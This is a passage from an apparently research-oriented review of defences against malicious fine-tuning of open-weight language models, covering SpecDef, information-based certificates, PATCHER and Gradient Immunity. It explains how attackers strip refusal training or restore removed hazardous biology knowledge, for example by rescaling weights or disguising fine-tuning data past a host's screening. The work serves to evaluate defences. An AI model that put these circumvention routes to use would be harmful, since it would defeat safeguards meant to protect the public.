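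Their method, SpecDef, adds steep directions to a finished model without changing its outputs. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a number α, so that each matrix stretches certain directions α times as much as before. An extra layer next to each matrix shrinks the same directions by α. The researchers prove that the greatest curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of such a matrix times a factor that depends on the surrounding layers. Unless that factor is zero, a large enough α raises the greatest curvature above any chosen level.

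High curvature alone doesn't prove that recovery is slow. The standard theorems give the number of steps that is enough in the worst case, and a particular attack may need fewer. In the example, an attacker who only had to change u could do it in one step at η = 0.0001. The claim that harmful training slows down therefore depends on experiments as well as the proof of high curvature.

In those experiments, SpecDef altered the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Hazardous biology knowledge had already been removed from one version of the model. With α = 10,000, every attempt to restore that knowledge diverged within about 20 steps, at all five learning rates. Some attempts to remove refusal still produced harmful models at this setting, but all such attempts diverged with α = 1,000,000. Scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one percentage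 point, even with α at a billion. An α that is too small can help the attacker, because larger gradients initially speed up some optimisers.

SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so the whole model is effectively frozen for anyone who trains in the usual way. This could suit a developer who wants to stop users from accidentally removing safeguards. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish preventing such accidents from defending against a deliberate attacker.

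### The price of undoing it

They also prove that an informed attacker can restore fast training. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the protected model. For every whole number k, there is a model with the same outputs, at most k times as many layers, and no singular value above

M^(1/k)

For M = 1,000,000, the limit is 1,000 with k = 2, 100 with k = 3, and 10 with k = 6. The attacker's work grows linearly with k, and squaring M only doubles the k that the attacker needs.

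A second theorem extends this limit to any defence that slows training by raising curvature without bound. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't greatly amplify changes. Under these conditions, large weight matrices are the only way to raise curvature without bound while preserving the model's outputs, so these defences all face the same problem. The theorem doesn't cover defences that work in other ways.

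Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested the limit on a model with 360 million parameters. Fine-tuning normally removes this model's safeguard within ten steps. The table shows how much larger the protected model had to become before it trained quickly again.

| Multiplier α, applied to all layers | Increase in model size |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | about 10 times |

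The sizes grow faster than the logarithm of α, because moderately large singular values in many layers multiply together. Even so, memory use rose only from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A tenfold increase would be a more serious obstacle with a model of hundreds of billions of parameters, though not for a state or a large company. The theorem shows that an attack with this overhead exists. It doesn't rule out an attack with less overhead, although the researchers think one is unlikely.

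### Removing the knowledge

Perhaps a model recovers quickly because refusal training only hides the harmful knowledge. A developer could then filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, or remove what the model has learned from it (unlearning). *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered the pretraining data for models of 6.9 billion parameters and reported that this made them resistant to tampering.

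Rosati, Carbo and colleagues asked whether the absence of information can certify a long recovery time. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about another. In their setting, it can be zero between the weights and a harmful dataset left out of training, or between the model's internal representation and the correct answers to a harmful task.

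The one-weight model from earlier has zero information in both senses and still recovers in one update. Let the input x be 1 or −1, the correct answer be x, and the model's output be ax. At release a = 0, so the output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. If the developer set a to 0 without using harmful data, the weight carries no information about those data either. Yet the harmful loss is ½(a − 1)², and one step with η = 1 brings it to zero.

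A certificate that depends only on the amount of information must give the same B to every model with the same amount. This model has zero information, so B can be at most 1 for every model with zero information, provided the family of attacks includes this attack. The model learns so fast because its input already contains the feature required for the task. Similarly, a language model that was never trained on text about a particular weapon may already have learned most of the chemistry or biology involved.

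Adding a second weight shows how little the information determines. Let the output be abx. With (a, b) = (0, 1) or (0, 0), the output is always zero. From (0, 1), one update with η = 1 leads to (1, 1), which is a perfect solution. From (0, 0), both gradients are zero and gradient descent never moves. The same information therefore goes with a recovery time of one in the first case and infinity in the second. (An attacker could escape the second case by changing b slightly before training.)

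A model can also retain all the information in harmful data while its output shows almost no effect. Suppose a model with one weight θ, which is also its output, trains with learning rate η = 0.1 on one harmful example, labelled 1 or −1, and then on 50 safe examples with target 0. The harmful example moves θ to 0.1 or −0.1, and the safe ones shrink it to about 0.0005 in size. The output is practically zero, but its sign still shows whether the harmful label was 1 or −1.

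### The Deep Ignorance models again

The same team then re-examined the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function, just as 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 give the same product, but gradient descent trains them at different speeds. The team rescaled some of each model's weights without changing its outputs, then trained all versions on hazardous biology questions for 293 updates. The accuracies are averages over three seeds.

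| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on held-out questions (%) | Median updates to 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's apparent resistance on the training questions and made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. So the original comparison depended on an arbitrary choice of how to write down the weights. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance once this choice is taken into account.

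The table supports a weaker conclusion. The faster filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one on held-out questions, which test recovered knowledge better than questions the model has trained on. With three seeds and a spread of two to five points, that gap is uncertain. The researchers also sped up only the filtered model. By their own definition of a certificate, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model, which might show a larger remaining advantage for filtering.

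Filtering or unlearning may slow an attack in practice. Under the theorem, however, a guarantee also requires an assumption about how the attack proceeds, beyond the knowledge the model contains at release.

### PATCHER

Developers of newer defences have responded to the weakness of short simulated attacks by making them longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which assumes an attacker with full access to the weights who may train all of them. PATCHER first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original for 1,000 steps to minimise

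½ × (loss on safe answers at θ + δ) + ½ × (loss on safe answers at θ)

so that the model would still give safe answers after the recorded attack. It goes through both stages 15 times. Using each δ for many steps makes long simulated attacks affordable, whereas TAR has to simulate new ones for every step of its defence.

In the standard test, the attacker fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. Averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, the attack succeeded 21% of the time against PATCHER and 51% against ordinary safety training. On Llama3-8B, using one set of prompts, it succeeded 56% of the time against PATCHER and 91% against ordinary safety training.

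These figures depend heavily on the language model that judged the answers. When four other models judged the Qwen2.5 results, the average success rate was 10 to 17% for PATCHER and 14 to 22% for ordinary safety training. PATCHER's rate was still lower with every judge, but only by three to six points instead of thirty.

In the paper's tests with adaptive attackers, changing only the optimiser moved the overall success rate from as low as 4% to as high as 45%. A higher learning rate pushed it above 60% in one set of tests with LoRA, and the protection also weakened as the fine-tuning dataset grew. The paper's theorems bound the error in the gradient that the defender uses during training but give no lower bound on recovery time, so PATCHER has no certificate.

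### Gradient Immunity

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different threat model, in which the developer releases a model with mostly trainable weights but keeps a small component protected, for example through encryption. The attacker controls the data and the training of everything else, but cannot delete, bypass or retrain the protected component.

That part sits after the last transformer layer and is meant to stop harmful examples from teaching the earlier layers anything. It uses the null-space idea from GuardSpace and AlphaEdit, but applies it to gradients. The developer collects the activations h of known harmful examples, written as rows, and builds a symmetric matrix W with hW = 0 for all of them. A "cubic" layer then computes

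O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

A small change dh in the activations h changes the cubic layer's output by 2(hW dhᵀ)h + (hWhᵀ)dh. Both terms contain hW, which is zero for the stored harmful examples, so the output doesn't change and no gradient passes back. Another layer reverses the cubic layer's effect on the activations, so the model's answers stay the same.

The two layers cannot both do their jobs perfectly. Where hW is exactly zero, the cubic layer outputs zero, and no later layer can reconstruct h. Where the second layer does reconstruct h, the pair returns its input unchanged, so its true gradient passes through unchanged as well. In practice, the method therefore adds an explicit rule that sets the gradient to zero whenever

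‖hW‖ / ‖h‖ ≤ τ

for a threshold τ that the developer fixes before release. This rule is an instruction in the training code, just as freezing is. Its force comes entirely from the assumption that the attacker cannot remove it.

With that assumption, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples left the attack success rate unchanged for both Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets. On two of the datasets, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples the developer had used to build W. The tests trained only the last five transformer layers, all of which come before the protected part. If the rule blocks the gradient of every training example, those layers cannot change, so the result follows almost directly from the design.

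On the third and hardest dataset, the rule also blocked 21% of harmless examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama. Huang and colleagues warn that harmful examples unlike the stored ones can escape the rule and gradually distort the activations it relies on. An exact W exists only for sets of up to a few dozen harmful examples, because larger sets leave no unused directions. The paper discusses how a developer might merge the protected part with neighbouring computations to make it harder to remove, but it doesn't present a finished, tested method.

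### Keeping control of the training

The most direct way for a provider to enforce a restriction is to keep the weights and run the fine-tuning for the customer. Huang and colleagues say their assumption is easier to satisfy when fine-tuning is hosted.

The customer may still supply the whole dataset, so only guarantees that hold for every dataset remain useful, such as an exact projector's protection of stored prompts. Screening the data helps against careless attackers. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), a hosted service flagged 99% of an openly harmful dataset and rejected the job, but a disguised attack got past the same screening. A host can also withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful, but no one can withdraw a downloaded copy.

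A developer might instead publish most of the weights and keep a few layers on its own servers. An attacker would then have to use those servers or train a replacement for the missing layers, so the protection would last only as long as training a replacement was expensive. Users could no longer run the model offline or without the developer's permission, which is much of what makes open weights attractive.

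Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest, as directions for future research, that hardware and cryptography might eventually enforce restrictions on models that leave the developer's hands. For instance, a chip could prove which program it is running, or encryption could permit certain computations on the weights without revealing them. Neither would prevent distillation, in which an attacker trains a different model on the protected model's answers. Their analysis doesn't cover distillation either.
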